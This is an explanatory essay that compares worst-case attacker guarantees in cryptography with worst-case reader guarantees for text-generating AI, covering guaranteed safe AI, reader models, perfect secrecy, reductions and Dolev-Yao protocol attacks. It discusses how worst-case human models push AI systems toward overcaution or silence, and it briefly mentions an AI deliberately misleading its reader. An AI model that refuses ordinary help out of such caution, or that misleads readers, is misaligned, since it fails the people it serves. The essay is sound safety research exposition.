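# Worst-case adversaries in cryptography and worst-case readers of AI text

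## Guarantees against every attacker and against every reader

A worst-case guarantee about a system holds in every case of a stated kind, including the most damaging ones. Cryptography, the study of secret and tamper-proof communication, depends on such guarantees. A proof that an encryption scheme is secure covers every attacker with at most a stated amount of computing power, whoever they are and whatever method they use. The schemes are still practical enough that people use them each time they pay for something online.

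Some researchers want the same kind of guarantee for artificial intelligence. This is hard for systems that write text, because a sentence harms nobody until someone reads it and acts, and readers differ in what they know, what they want and how carefully they read. If a system must guarantee that no answer will ever lead any possible reader into harm, the only safe option seems to be writing nothing. Whether that is right, and what a weaker guarantee would be worth, depends on choices that cryptographers made long ago for attackers but that are much less settled for readers.

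### The parts of a worst-case guarantee

Guarantees of this kind share one form: for every member of this class, the chance of this bad event is at most this much. In symbols,

$$\Pr[\,B \mid c\,] \le p \quad \text{for every } c \in C,$$

where $C$ is the class, $B$ the event and $p$ the number. For an encryption scheme, the class is a set of attackers (the adversary class), the event is that an attacker learns something about the hidden message, and the number is so small that nobody need plan for it.

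A guarantee that holds for every member of a class is stronger than an average failure rate. A system that fails one time in a thousand on average across its users might never fail for 999 people and always fail for the thousandth. A worst-case bound of one in a thousand rules this out, because no user's risk can exceed one in a thousand.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), drew a similar contrast with the usual ways of checking a language model before release. In an evaluation, testers give the model a finite list of prompts, and the developer releases it if the share of unsafe answers stays below some percentage. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke an unsafe answer, and the developer releases the model if they fail. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that, from every one of an infinite family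 of starting conditions, the chance that events take an unsafe course is at most $p$ per cent. The percentage could be the same as in the evaluation, but no list of tests can cover an infinite family, so the guarantee needs an argument that also covers untested conditions.

Researchers who cannot prove a guarantee can weaken it by shrinking the class of attackers or readers, narrowing the event or raising the probability $p$. Raising $p$ to 1 makes the guarantee vacuous, because every system meets it. A guarantee is also vacuous if it is so strict that only a system that does nothing useful meets it.

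### Guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI is a prominent attempt to give AI systems guarantees of this form. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) grouped several research agendas under that name and gave them a common definition. A guaranteed safe system has three components besides the AI itself. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee, that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

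In the formal version, the AI is a policy, a rule that turns the history of what it has observed and done into probabilities for its next action. The world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. The specification gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability that somebody gets hurt, and the verifier computes or estimates that value. The system qualifies if the value lies in a permissible range, say below one in a million. The model returns a set of distributions to handle cases where nobody knows which odds apply; a single distribution would be enough for a fair die, whose odds are known. A worst-case guarantee has to hold for every distribution in the set, so the class it covers consists of the possibilities the world model leaves open.

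The argument for this extra work comes from older branches of engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues cite figures indicating that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Materials and inspection improved too, so theory was not the only cause. They argue that testing alone always relies on the assumption that the future will resemble the test. A self-driving car may cover a million miles without a test driver intervening, but that record becomes weaker evidence of safety if people then learn to drive more aggressively around such cars.

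Under their definition, the world model should also cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, conservatively overapproximate them. An overapproximate model includes every outcome that can really occur, plus others that perhaps cannot. A proof that holds for all of these outcomes also holds for the ones that can occur, so including extra outcomes doesn't compromise safety. It can make the method less useful, however, because the verifier may reject a good system over an outcome that could never have happened.

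An engineer can design a bridge for the worst case with little drawback. She does not know what will cross it in the next fifty years, but she can assume that every lane is packed with lorries at the legal weight limit. If that limit is 44 tonnes and six lorries fit on the span, the load is 264 tonnes, and with a margin for overloaded lorries she might design for 400. Such a queue will probably never form, so the bridge contains more steel than it needs, but the extra steel does not make it less useful. This approach works because only so many lorries fit on a span, and because a bridge that bears the heaviest load will also bear lighter ones, apart from a few lopsided loads that engineers check separately.

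Any such guarantee is only as good as the model behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model goes wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon$ at one in a thousand and a hundred steps, that minimum is about 90 per cent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, gives a 100 per cent guarantee under specified assumptions. It also says that current methods cannot support strong assurances about how the most capable AI systems will behave.

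The approach has had some successes where its assumptions concern software. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan that ARIA issued in May 2026, Ammann cites formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The revised programme concentrates on software and on physical systems that software controls, beginning with cybersecurity. Its example applications include power grids, medical devices and hospital triage, but no system that converses with the public. Ammann attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and to worse prospects for international agreement, so it is not a judgment on whether anyone could verify a conversation.

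### Putting a reader in the model

When the output is text, its effects depend on what the reader believes and does, so the world model has to include the reader. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a specification that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. They note that a robust version would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm can depend in complicated ways on many facts about the world. The specification could instead forbid advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. It is also easy to leave the reader out of the world model. In one of their examples, an AI diagnoses diseases and recommends treatment, and the world model describes the human body and the environmental factors behind disease, but not what the patient does with the recommendation.

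Defining harm also requires a baseline. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition on which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and an alternative event would have led to a better one. Dalrymple's more specific test is the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Ammann keeps that comparison as an example. For a system that writes text, doing nothing means giving a fixed harmless reply, such as silence, called the null output. The quantity of interest is how much more harm an answer causes than the null output would.

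A reader, for these purposes, is a function. It takes a text, together with what the person already knows, and returns what the person does:

$$r(\text{text}, \text{prior knowledge}) = \text{action}.$$

A reader's beliefs are part of the function that represents the reader. If two people with the same prior knowledge draw different conclusions from a sentence and act differently, they are represented by two different functions. The definition also covers a long conversation, if "text" means everything the system has written so far.

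*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) uses a richer version, in which the person has a hidden internal state that determines what they do next and changes during the exchange. In its example, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. The advice to take a bowl is harmless at that moment, but the child may pick a metal one and put it in the microwave a few steps later. A safe system has to predict this and specify a microwave-safe bowl at the start. A filter that looked for dangerous sentences would miss the problem, because no single sentence in the exchange is dangerous.

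The modeller still has to decide which functions belong in the class. Bajcsy and Fisac make this choice adjustable. For each situation, the modeller fixes a set of actions that the person might take. The most conservative set contains every possible action, and smaller sets leave some out, such as knowingly doing the harmful thing. The AI then plays a game against an imaginary opponent who always picks the worst action in the set. Any strategy that avoids failure against this opponent also avoids failure with any person whose actions stay in the set.

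A cautious modeller has good reasons to favour the most conservative setting. Leaving out a function assumes that no actual person behaves that way, and if someone does, the guarantee doesn't cover them. Rare reactions also become likely when a system has many users. Bajcsy and Fisac put ChatGPT's weekly users at 100 million in 2023, and among that many people, about ten would have a reaction found in one person in ten million. They hold that an AI should be able to maintain safety for "any conceivable human behavior", since it cannot observe the user's internal state.

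There is also no good theory of people that separates impossible readers from merely odd ones. Worden (2026), in the draft paper *AI and World Models*, argues that a physical theory has fairly precise limits of validity, accounts for a great deal of data from a few assumptions, and usually predicts what will happen, whereas theories of human behaviour do none of this. A modeller who admits this, Worden argues, must spread probability over many outcomes and so veto more of what the AI proposes. This is perhaps too harsh on the social sciences, which can often predict how crowds behave, but a worst-case guarantee has to hold for individuals.

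Dalrymple and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They observe that a highly accurate and interpretable model of human behaviour would itself amount to a general AI, so they suggest that the world model should list a set of possible behaviours for each person and that the verifier should check every one. They don't specify how large the set should be. The highest level on their scale of world models is a specification that holds in all possible worlds and so needs no model, but they rule out that degree of rigour for social phenomena. They answer critics who think the world is too complex to model by arguing that if an AI can reliably carry out dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That reply seems fair when the worry is an AI that deliberately misleads its reader. It is weaker when somebody misreads an honest answer, because a misreading can happen even if nobody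 could have predicted it.

Bajcsy and Fisac report that machines designed around the worst conceivable human tend to be overcautious even in ordinary encounters, a drawback roboticists already know. If the only aim were to keep a machine from failing, they add, "we could simply not turn it on".

### One answer, three readers

Suppose three people who take blood pressure tablets ask a chatbot whether it is normal to feel dizzy when they stand up. The chatbot tells each of them that dizziness is a common side effect of these tablets, that it often passes, and that anyone who still has it after a week should see a doctor. Anna waits a week, still feels dizzy, sees her doctor and gets a lower dose. Ben takes "side effect" to mean that the tablets are making him ill, and stops taking them that evening. He has heart disease, and stopping some of these drugs abruptly can cause a heart attack. Carla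 reads that dizziness is common and stops worrying about hers, which is caused by a bleeding ulcer.

A careful writer would add a line telling people not to stop their tablets. That would help Ben, but it could also keep a fourth reader, who is having a dangerous reaction, on a drug he ought to stop at once. More warnings would help some people, but others would not read to the end of them. The bridge engineer can design for the heaviest load because a bridge that holds it will also hold lighter ones. Readers cannot be ranked this way, because wording that protects one may harm another.

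If the class of readers contains every function from text to actions, a short proof shows that only the null output, silence, is safe. For any wording, some function in the class responds to that exact wording with a disaster and to silence by doing nothing. Yet Anna asked because she needed to know, and silence would have left her dizzy and liable to fall. A guarantee about text appears to become worthless when it has to cover every possible reader, even though considering every possible attacker is part of what makes encryption trustworthy.

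There are four possible responses to this result. The first is to accept it and conclude that no useful bound covers every reader. The second is to promise safety only for readers who meet some stated condition, much as cryptographers promise security only against attackers with limited computing power. The third is to cover every reader but make the guarantee relative, so that it limits how much worse people fare than under some baseline other than silence. The fourth is to restrict who reads the answers or what the system can say.

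## How limits on computation make encryption provable and usable

Strangers may read an encrypted message and act on it, as they may with any other text. The sender cannot choose these strangers, know what they want or predict what they will do. A cryptographer can still guarantee that the message is practically useless to any of them, while the intended receiver can read it in full.

### Perfect secrecy

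Suppose a general has to tell an officer whether to attack, and writes the answer as a single bit $m$, 1 for yes and 0 for no. When the two last met, they tossed a coin and each noted the result as another bit $k$, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. This bit is their key. The general now computes

$$c = m \oplus k,$$

where $\oplus$, called XOR, gives 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. She broadcasts the result $c$, the ciphertext, by radio. The officer computes $c \oplus k$, which cancels the key and returns $m$.

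An enemy who picks up a 1 has two explanations for it. Either the answer is yes and the coin fell tails, or the answer is no and the coin fell heads. The coin was fair, so the ciphertext favours neither. If the enemy thought beforehand that an attack was 70 per cent likely, Bayes' rule leaves him where he was:

$$\Pr[m=1 \mid c=1] = \frac{0.7 \times 0.5}{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = 0.7.$$

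A faster computer would not help him, because each answer has one key that fits it and nothing in the ciphertext favours either answer.

This scheme is the one-time pad, here for a message of one bit. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Shannon used a similar yes-or-no example and defined perfect secrecy in general. A system has perfect secrecy if intercepting a ciphertext never changes the enemy's probabilities for the possible messages, whatever those probabilities were. Shannon proved that this holds exactly when, for each ciphertext, every message is equally likely to produce it. He allowed the enemy unlimited time and manpower. He also assumed that the enemy knows how the system works and lacks only the key, since designers must expect somebody to discover their method eventually.

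Shannon justified the definition partly by what the enemy might do. If the ciphertext changes none of his probabilities, it cannot alter any action that depends on them. The point is easy to restate for the readers of the previous section, since an eavesdropper is also a function from text and prior knowledge to actions. For every such function $r$ and every action $a$,

$$\Pr[r(c) = a \mid m = 0] = \Pr[r(c) = a \mid m = 1],$$

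because $c$ is a fair coin toss in both cases. The enemy might still shell the camp whenever he hears a 1, but he would have been just as likely to shell it if the general had sent the opposite order. This holds for every function from text to actions, however strange, and the officer still gets his order.

The message can be useful to the officer and secret from the enemy because the officer has the key and the enemy does not. Shannon observed that this is in general the only difference between them. A system with one fixed rule and no choice of key provides no secrecy, because anyone who knows the rule can reverse it as the officer does.

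### The price of a perfect key

For a longer message, the general and the officer toss one coin per bit and encrypt each bit with its own toss, so the key is as long as the message. Shannon proved that no equally secret scheme can use a shorter key. Every possible message must be able to produce any given ciphertext the enemy might intercept, or the enemy could rule out some messages. Each message needs a different key to produce that ciphertext, because if one key turned two messages into the same ciphertext, the officer could not tell which one the general had sent. There must therefore be at least as many keys as messages. Since there are $2^n$ possible messages of $n$ bits, the key must have at least $n$ bits.

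Nor can the two of them save effort by using a key twice. If they encrypt $m_1$ and $m_2$ with the same $k$, the enemy can combine the two ciphertexts:

$$c_1 \oplus c_2 = (m_1 \oplus k) \oplus (m_2 \oplus k) = m_1 \oplus m_2.$$

If two messages are encrypted with the same one-time pad, an eavesdropper can combine the ciphertexts to cancel out the key and learn where the messages differ. A company that wanted to send a gigabyte of records would first have to deliver a gigabyte of random bits by some secure route, and never reuse them. Shannon thought perfectly secret systems were suitable for correspondence at the highest levels of command, or where only a few messages are possible.

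Computer networks made the problem worse. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) pointed out that $n$ users form $(n^2-n)/2$ pairs, each of which might want to talk privately. For a million users, that is about 500 billion pairs. Even with short keys, people could not realistically arrange a secret for every pair in advance, or wait for a courier before doing business with a stranger.

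### Attackers with limited computing power

Diffie and Hellman called a system unconditionally secure if it resists an attacker with unlimited computation, as the one-time pad does. They called it computationally secure if such an attacker could break it, but doing so would take a prohibitive amount of computation. The ciphertext of a computationally secure system contains enough information to determine both the message and the key, so the system protects the message only because working them out would take an infeasible amount of time or memory.

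This change of standard allowed short keys. It also made possible what Diffie and Hellman called a public key cryptosystem, in which the receiver publishes one key for encrypting and keeps another for decrypting. Anyone can look up the public key and send the receiver a private message, even if the two have never met. The keys are mathematically related, so an attacker with unlimited computation could derive the private key from the public one, but the designer makes this infeasible by ensuring that it would take, say, $10^{100}$ instructions. When Diffie and Hellman wrote, building such a system was still largely an open problem.

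An attacker might find a shortcut. Shannon had already described this danger using the simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. The cipher has $26!$ keys, about $4 \times 10^{26}$. A machine that tried one every microsecond would need trillions of years to find the right one. People nevertheless solve such ciphers as newspaper puzzles by working out one letter at a time. They count letters, guess that the most common one stands for E, check the guess against the rest of the text, and go on to the next letter. Shannon calculated that 88 tests would be enough if each test halved the number of remaining keys.

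Neither a large number of keys nor resistance to every known attack proves that a cipher is secure. Shannon observed that new methods had later broken many systems designed to withstand the known ones. He suggested instead building a cipher so that breaking it requires solving some problem known to be laborious. That would set a minimum on the attacker's work, whatever the method. He could not yet turn the idea into theorems, partly because nobody had precisely defined what it meant to break a computationally secure cipher.

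### What counts as a break

Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, aimed to prevent an attacker who knows the encryption method and sees the ciphertext from learning anything about the message, not just from recovering it. Their example was a card game played over the telephone, which is spoiled if a player can tell the colour of an opponent's card, even without identifying the card. In the journal version, *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) added that a function may be hard to reverse for random numbers but easy to reverse for English sentences, which are far from random.

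A public key allows an even simpler attack. If the general's system always turns "yes" into the same ciphertext, the enemy can encrypt "yes" with the public key and compare the result with the ciphertext he intercepted. No such deterministic system can hide a message the attacker can guess. Goldwasser and Micali therefore designed encryption in which each message has many possible ciphertexts and the sender picks one at random.

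Their scheme works as follows with small numbers. The receiver chooses two primes, say 7 and 11, keeps them private and publishes their product, 77. A number is a square modulo 77 if it is the remainder when some square is divided by 77. The receiver also publishes a number that is not a square modulo 77, here 6. To send a 0, the sender picks a random $x$ that shares no factor with 77, squares it and sends the remainder after dividing by 77. To send a 1, she multiplies the square by 6 before taking the remainder. If $x$ is 2, 3 or 10, a 0 is sent as 4, 9 or 23, and a 1 as 24, 54 or 61. The receiver then divides the number by 7. The remainder is 1, 2 or 4 for a 0, and 3, 5 or 6 for a 1.

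Anyone can factor 77, so these numbers provide no security. When the two primes have hundreds of digits each, nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to tell the two kinds of number apart without the factors. Goldwasser and Micali assumed that no efficient way exists, which is called the quadratic residuosity assumption. Their original scheme produced long ciphertexts, because it turned each bit of the message into about as many bits as the key. In practice, people usually send a short key by public-key encryption and then encrypt the message with a faster cipher.

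Goldwasser and Micali called their standard semantic security. An attacker may want to know some fact about a message, such as the suit of a card. Without the ciphertext, the attacker can do no better than guess the most likely value, which for a card from a well-shuffled pack is right a quarter of the time. A system is semantically secure if an attacker with limited computing power cannot do noticeably better with the ciphertext, even when the attacker chooses which fact to guess. The fact can be any function of the message, including one that no computer could calculate.

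### The indistinguishability game

Semantic security expresses what users want, but it is awkward to prove because it concerns every possible fact about every possible set of messages. Goldwasser and Micali gave another definition, based on a game, and proved that any system that meets it is also semantically secure. The usual modern form of the game has a referee and an attacker, who play as follows.

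1. The referee generates a public and a private key and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, $m_0$ and $m_1$.
3. The referee tosses a fair coin to pick a bit $b$, encrypts $m_b$ and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The attacker computes for as long as its budget allows and then announces a guess $b'$.

The attacker wins if $b' = b$. Since a blind guess wins half the time, the winning rate alone is not the right measure. Cryptographers use the advantage, which compares how often the attacker guesses 1 in the two cases:

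$$\mathrm{Adv} = \bigl|\Pr[b'=1 \mid b=1] - \Pr[b'=1 \mid b=0]\bigr| = 2\,\bigl|\Pr[b'=b] - \tfrac12\bigr|.$$

An attacker who guesses blindly has an advantage of 0, one who is right 51 per cent of the time has 0.02, and one who is always right has 1.

For a public-key system, the advantage can't be exactly zero against every attacker, since an attacker might guess the private key by luck. The definition requires only that the advantage shrink quickly as the keys get longer. It uses a security parameter $k$, such as the length of the primes, which the user can raise with a moderate increase in computation. In the scheme above, the time to decrypt a message grows with $k^3$, so doubling $k$ makes decryption about eight times slower. The adversary class consists of all attackers whose work grows no faster than some polynomial in $k$. The system is secure if every one of them has a negligible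 advantage.

A quantity $\varepsilon(k)$ is negligible if, for every polynomial $P$, it is smaller than $1/P(k)$ once $k$ is large enough. The function $2^{-k}$ is negligible. It is still larger than $1/k^{10}$ at $k = 50$, but at $k = 100$ it is more than a billion times smaller, and the ratio between them keeps growing. The function $1/k^{10}$ is not negligible, because $1/k^{11}$ is smaller. This definition suits repeated attacks because an attack with a negligible chance of success still has a negligible total chance when repeated a polynomial number of times.

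In *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, Sloan (1986) compared the two definitions by Goldwasser and Micali with a third by the computer scientist Andrew Yao and showed that all three are essentially equivalent. It is reassuring that different approaches led to equivalent definitions, because a definition so far from everyday talk of secrecy could easily be wrong.

### Proof by reduction

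Cryptographers cannot examine attackers one at a time, so they prove that no efficient attacker wins the game by showing how to turn any successful attacker into a solver for a problem that mathematicians believe is hard. This method, called a reduction, carries out Shannon's suggestion. For Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, the hard problem is deciding whether a given number $z$ is one of the squares or one of the numbers that stand for 1.

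Suppose an attacker can tell the encryptions of two $\ell$-bit messages apart with advantage $\varepsilon$, meaning that the rate at which it outputs 1 differs by $\varepsilon$ between them. The proof changes one message into the other by flipping one bit at a time, which takes at most $\ell$ steps, so at least one step must change that rate by $\varepsilon/\ell$ or more. The solver finds such a step by running the attacker on many sample encryptions and counting its answers.

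That step gives two messages that differ in a single place. The solver now builds a ciphertext. It encrypts the bits that the two messages share in the ordinary way, and in the remaining place it puts $z$, the number it has to classify. If $z$ is a square, the result is a genuine encryption of the message with a 0 in that place. Otherwise it is a genuine encryption of the message with a 1 there. The attacker answers differently in these two cases, and the solver takes its answer as a verdict on $z$. Goldwasser and Micali calculated that the verdict is right with a probability of at least

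$$\frac12 + \frac{\varepsilon}{5\ell}.$$

They also showed that, under the quadratic residuosity assumption, no efficient method does this even slightly better than guessing. So no efficient attacker can have more than a negligible advantage.

The solver only gives the attacker inputs and reads its answers, regardless of how the attacker works. A short proof can therefore cover an infinite class of attackers, including letter counting, methods not yet invented and programs that nobody understands.

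This conclusion holds only if the underlying problem is hard. Goldwasser and Micali noted that complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, could not yet prove that problems of this kind are. They relied instead on problems in number theory for which mathematicians had found no efficient method in centuries. Finding one would remove the guarantee, and some cryptographic assumptions have failed. The reduction lets many people study one problem instead of having to consider every possible attack separately.

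### The numbers for a given key

A bank cannot judge the security of its current key from a guarantee about all sufficiently large $k$. It needs concrete security, which gives an attacker's resources and the resulting chance of success as numbers.

The simplest attack is to try keys one by one. Suppose that a cipher has a random 128-bit key and that an attacker tries $2^{80}$ different keys, recognising the right one if it comes up. The chance of success is

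$$\frac{2^{80}}{2^{128}} = 2^{-48} \approx 3.6 \times 10^{-15},$$

or about 3.6 in $10^{15}$. The budget is generous. A million machines that each tested a billion keys a second would need about 38 years to try $2^{80}$ keys. To try all $2^{128}$, they would need about ten quadrillion years.

If the owner adds one bit to the key, a full search takes twice as long, and the chance that $2^{80}$ guesses succeed falls by half. Adding ten bits makes the search 1,024 times as long, while the owner only has to store ten more bits and perhaps run a slightly slower cipher. Computational security is practical because the attacker's work grows so much faster than the owner's. The designer does not have to predict an attacker's resources accurately, because overestimating them by a factor of a thousand adds only about ten bits to the key.

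The calculation covers only attackers who guess keys. To cover all others, the designer needs either a direct assumption that no better attack on the cipher exists or a reduction with explicit numbers. Reductions can lose a good deal on the way. If an attacker has an advantage of one in a thousand against messages a million bits long, the bound above gives a solver that beats guessing by only

$$\frac{10^{-3}}{5 \times 10^{6}} = 2 \times 10^{-10},$$

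or one in five billion. To rule out that attacker, the designer must assume that nobody can gain even this tiny edge on the hard problem, which may call for a longer key than the problem would otherwise need.

### What "any attacker" covers

Attackers may use any strategy that their limited computing power allows. Goldwasser and Micali's theorem holds for every set of messages and every probability distribution over them, so it covers an attacker who already knows that the message is one of two sentences and only has to find out which. Diffie and Hellman classified attacks by what the attacker can obtain. The weakest attacker has only ciphertexts. A stronger one also has some of the matching messages, perhaps because a company encrypted a press release and later published it. The strongest can choose messages and have them encrypted. A firm might approximate this by sending a proposal to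 a competitor, whose staff then encrypt it for their head office. Diffie and Hellman recommended certifying systems against the more formidable threats, partly because this makes a system's security easier to assess.

The guarantee also covers anything the attacker might do with the result. Suppose a burglar intercepts a family's encrypted message, which reads either "we are away" or "we are home". He studies the ciphertext by any method he likes and then decides whether to break in. He can play the indistinguishability game with these two messages by guessing 1 whenever he would break in. His advantage is then the difference between the burglary rates in the two cases. If no attacker with his resources has an advantage above $2^{-48}$, then sending "away" instead of "home" raises the risk of a burglary by at most $2^{-48}$. The proof assumes nothing about how the burglar makes his decision,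 beyond the limit on his resources. Because it limits what the ciphertext can convey to him, it also limits how much the choice of message can affect any action he bases on the ciphertext.

The guarantee covers only attackers who don't have the key. If the burglar steals the key or bribes a member of the family, the game no longer describes him. The guarantee doesn't cover the intended receiver either, who has the key and is supposed to understand the message. Ben, who stopped his heart tablets after reading a chatbot's answer, very probably received that answer over an encrypted connection. The encryption kept strangers from reading it but did not affect what he did with it. In some systems, such as databases that answer questions from the public, the user and the attacker may be the same person, so there is no key to separate them.

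The guarantees also exclude attackers with unlimited computation, except in the case of the one-time pad and its relatives. They don't cover events that the game leaves out, either. Goldwasser and Micali's attacker taps the line but doesn't interfere with messages. Diffie and Hellman warned that a system that keeps messages private will not in general stop somebody from recording an old message and sending it again. The two messages in the game have the same length, so the definition doesn't require encryption to hide a message's length. An eavesdropper also learns something from seeing that somebody sent a message. Shannon addressed this by adding a blank message to the list, which the sender encrypts and transmits when there is nothing to say. The game also doesn't represent a device's timing or power use, either of which may reveal its key.

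### Other limits on attackers

Computing power is the most familiar limit, but cryptographers choose others when they suit the task. A common task is a joint calculation among people who do not trust one another. Four colleagues, Ana, Bo, Cem and Dee, want to know the total of their salaries without revealing any individual salary. Ana picks a random number below ten million, adds her salary and passes the sum to Bo. Bo, Cem and Dee each add their own salary in turn, and Dee returns the result to Ana, who subtracts her random number and announces the total. Whenever a sum reaches ten million, they subtract ten million from it. Each number that Bo, Cem or Dee receives is therefore equally likely to be any number in the range, so on its own it reveals nothing about the salaries behind it.

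The method works if the four are semi-honest, meaning they follow the instructions but may try to learn whatever they can from what they see. It does not stop Ana from announcing a false total. It also fails if the wrong two people cooperate. For example, Ana and Cem can work out Bo's salary by subtracting the number Ana gave Bo from the number Bo gave Cem.

To resist such coalitions, a designer sets a corruption threshold $t$, the maximum number of participants who may work together against the rest. Each person then splits a secret $s$ into shares. For $t = 1$, the person draws a random line with height $s$ at position 0, then gives the first colleague the line's height at position 1, the second its height at position 2, and so on. If the secret is 5 and the slope is 3, the shares are 8, 11 and 14. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret. The share 8 alone is consistent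 with a secret of 5 and slope 3, a secret of 6 and slope 2, and every other secret with some slope. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime number, seeing one share leaves every possible secret as likely as it was before.

For a larger threshold, the line is replaced by a random polynomial curve of degree $t$. Any $t+1$ shares determine the curve, while $t$ shares reveal nothing about the secret. The colleagues can still compute their total, because each adds up the shares they received, and these sums are shares of the total. No amount of computing helps a coalition of $t$ or fewer. The proof doesn't depend on any problem being hard to compute, but it does depend on a correct estimate of how many participants might conspire. Protocols that must also withstand participants who lie usually need a lower threshold, often less than a third of the group.

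The bounded-storage model limits memory instead. Suppose that a satellite broadcasts random bits faster than anyone can record them all. Two people who share a short key use it to select 50 positions in the stream, and they combine those 50 bits by XOR into one bit of a one-time pad. An eavesdropper with room for half the stream must decide what to keep before learning which positions matter. If she simply stores half the bits, the chance that she has all 50 is about

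$$2^{-50} \approx 10^{-15},$$

and if even one is missing, she knows nothing about the result. A full proof also has to cover an eavesdropper who stores some clever summary of the stream rather than the bits themselves. Once the broadcast is over, the protection lasts. She can later steal the short key and buy unlimited computers, but the bits she failed to store no longer exist anywhere.

### Simulation

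Participants in a joint calculation are supposed to learn something, so a rule that they learn nothing would be too strict. Cryptographers instead use simulation, which means showing that an attacker, working alone from information it already had or was entitled to receive, could have produced whatever it gets out of the protocol.

Goldwasser and Micali proposed that with secure encryption, whatever someone can efficiently compute about a message with the ciphertext, they could also efficiently compute without it. An attacker might try to work out a fact about a secret message from its ciphertext. A simulator that has only the public key can encrypt a row of zeros as long as the message and run the attacker on that instead. If the attacker did noticeably better with the real ciphertext, someone could use it to tell the two ciphertexts apart and win the indistinguishability game. In a secure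 system, the attacker therefore does about as well with the zeros, which contain nothing about the message, so the simulator can work out the fact about as well without the real ciphertext.

The same argument works for the salaries. Before the announcement, Bo sees only one random number, which he could have drawn himself. Ana sees her own random number, her salary and the sum that comes back to her. She can calculate that sum herself from the total, which she is entitled to know, so she learns nothing else from the protocol.

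A simulation proof does not establish that the permitted result is harmless. If only Ana and Bo take part, Ana can work out Bo's salary by subtracting her own from the total. The protocol still meets the definition, because she needs only the total and her own salary to do this.

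## The Dolev-Yao attacker and protocol models with fallible people

An attacker can sometimes learn a secret without breaking the encryption, by exploiting the rules for exchanging messages. *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) gives a short example. Alice sends Bob a secret encrypted with his public key, and Bob confirms receipt by sending the secret back encrypted with hers. Each message also carries the names of its sender and receiver, unencrypted. Ivan, who controls the line between them, intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with his, and passes it on. Bob now thinks the secret came from Ivan, so he sends it back encrypted with Ivan's public key, and Ivan decrypts it.

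Ivan exploited the protocol, the rules for who sends what to whom and in what order, without breaking any encryption. The attacker in Goldwasser and Micali's game only listens, so a proof about that game doesn't cover Ivan's attack.

Such flaws are hard to spot by eye. Dolev and Yao proved that the protocol becomes secure if each sender adds their name to the secret before encrypting it. They also showed that an apparent improvement, a second layer of encryption, makes it insecure again. In this version, Alice encrypts the secret, adds her name and encrypts the result, and Bob does the same in his reply. Ivan records Bob's reply, adds his own name, encrypts it all with Alice's public key and sends it to her as if it were a secret of his own. Following the protocol, Alice removes two layers of encryption and returns what she finds, encrypted for Ivan. He now has the original secret under a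 single layer of her encryption. He encrypts this with his name in the same way and sends it to Alice, who returns the secret itself.

### An attacker limited to listed operations

Dolev and Yao let their attacker obtain, intercept and replace any message on the network. He is also a legitimate user, so he and other users can start conversations with each other. But he cannot break the encryption, tamper with the directory of public keys or learn anyone else's private key. The adversary class therefore depends on what attackers can do with messages rather than on how much they can compute.

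The definition of security is cautious too. Some of Ivan's attacks work only if Alice starts a conversation with Bob, which she might never do. Dolev and Yao still counted a protocol as insecure if any such sequence of events would reveal the secret, because they were "concerned with the worst-case possibility".

Dolev and Yao found that a protocol in which people only encrypt and decrypt is secure if and only if it meets two conditions. Every message must have at least one layer of encryption under the sender's or the receiver's public key, and nobody composing a reply may apply their own private key without also applying their own public key. Bob violates the second condition in the opening example. He removes his layer of encryption and adds only the other person's, so anyone can get him to decrypt a message by sending it to him.

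Later researchers extended this approach to many more operations. In these symbolic models, as Cortier and Kremer (2017), in *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols*, explain, a message is a formal term that records how somebody built it but not its actual bits. The term $\mathrm{senc}(x,k)$ stands for $x$ encrypted with a shared key $k$, and $\langle x,y\rangle$ stands for $x$ and $y$ joined together. For public-key encryption, $\mathrm{pk}(k)$ is the public key that belongs to the private key $k$, and $\mathrm{aenc}(x,\mathrm{pk}(k))$ is $x$ encrypted with it. The attacker's abilities are a list of deduction rules. In each rule, the attacker needs the terms above the line to obtain the term below it:

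$$\frac{x \quad y}{\langle x,y\rangle} \qquad \frac{\langle x,y\rangle}{x} \qquad \frac{\langle x,y\rangle}{y}$$

$$\frac{x \quad k}{\mathrm{senc}(x,k)} \qquad \frac{\mathrm{senc}(x,k) \quad k}{x}$$

$$\frac{x \quad y}{\mathrm{aenc}(x,y)} \qquad \frac{\mathrm{aenc}(x,\mathrm{pk}(k)) \quad k}{x}$$

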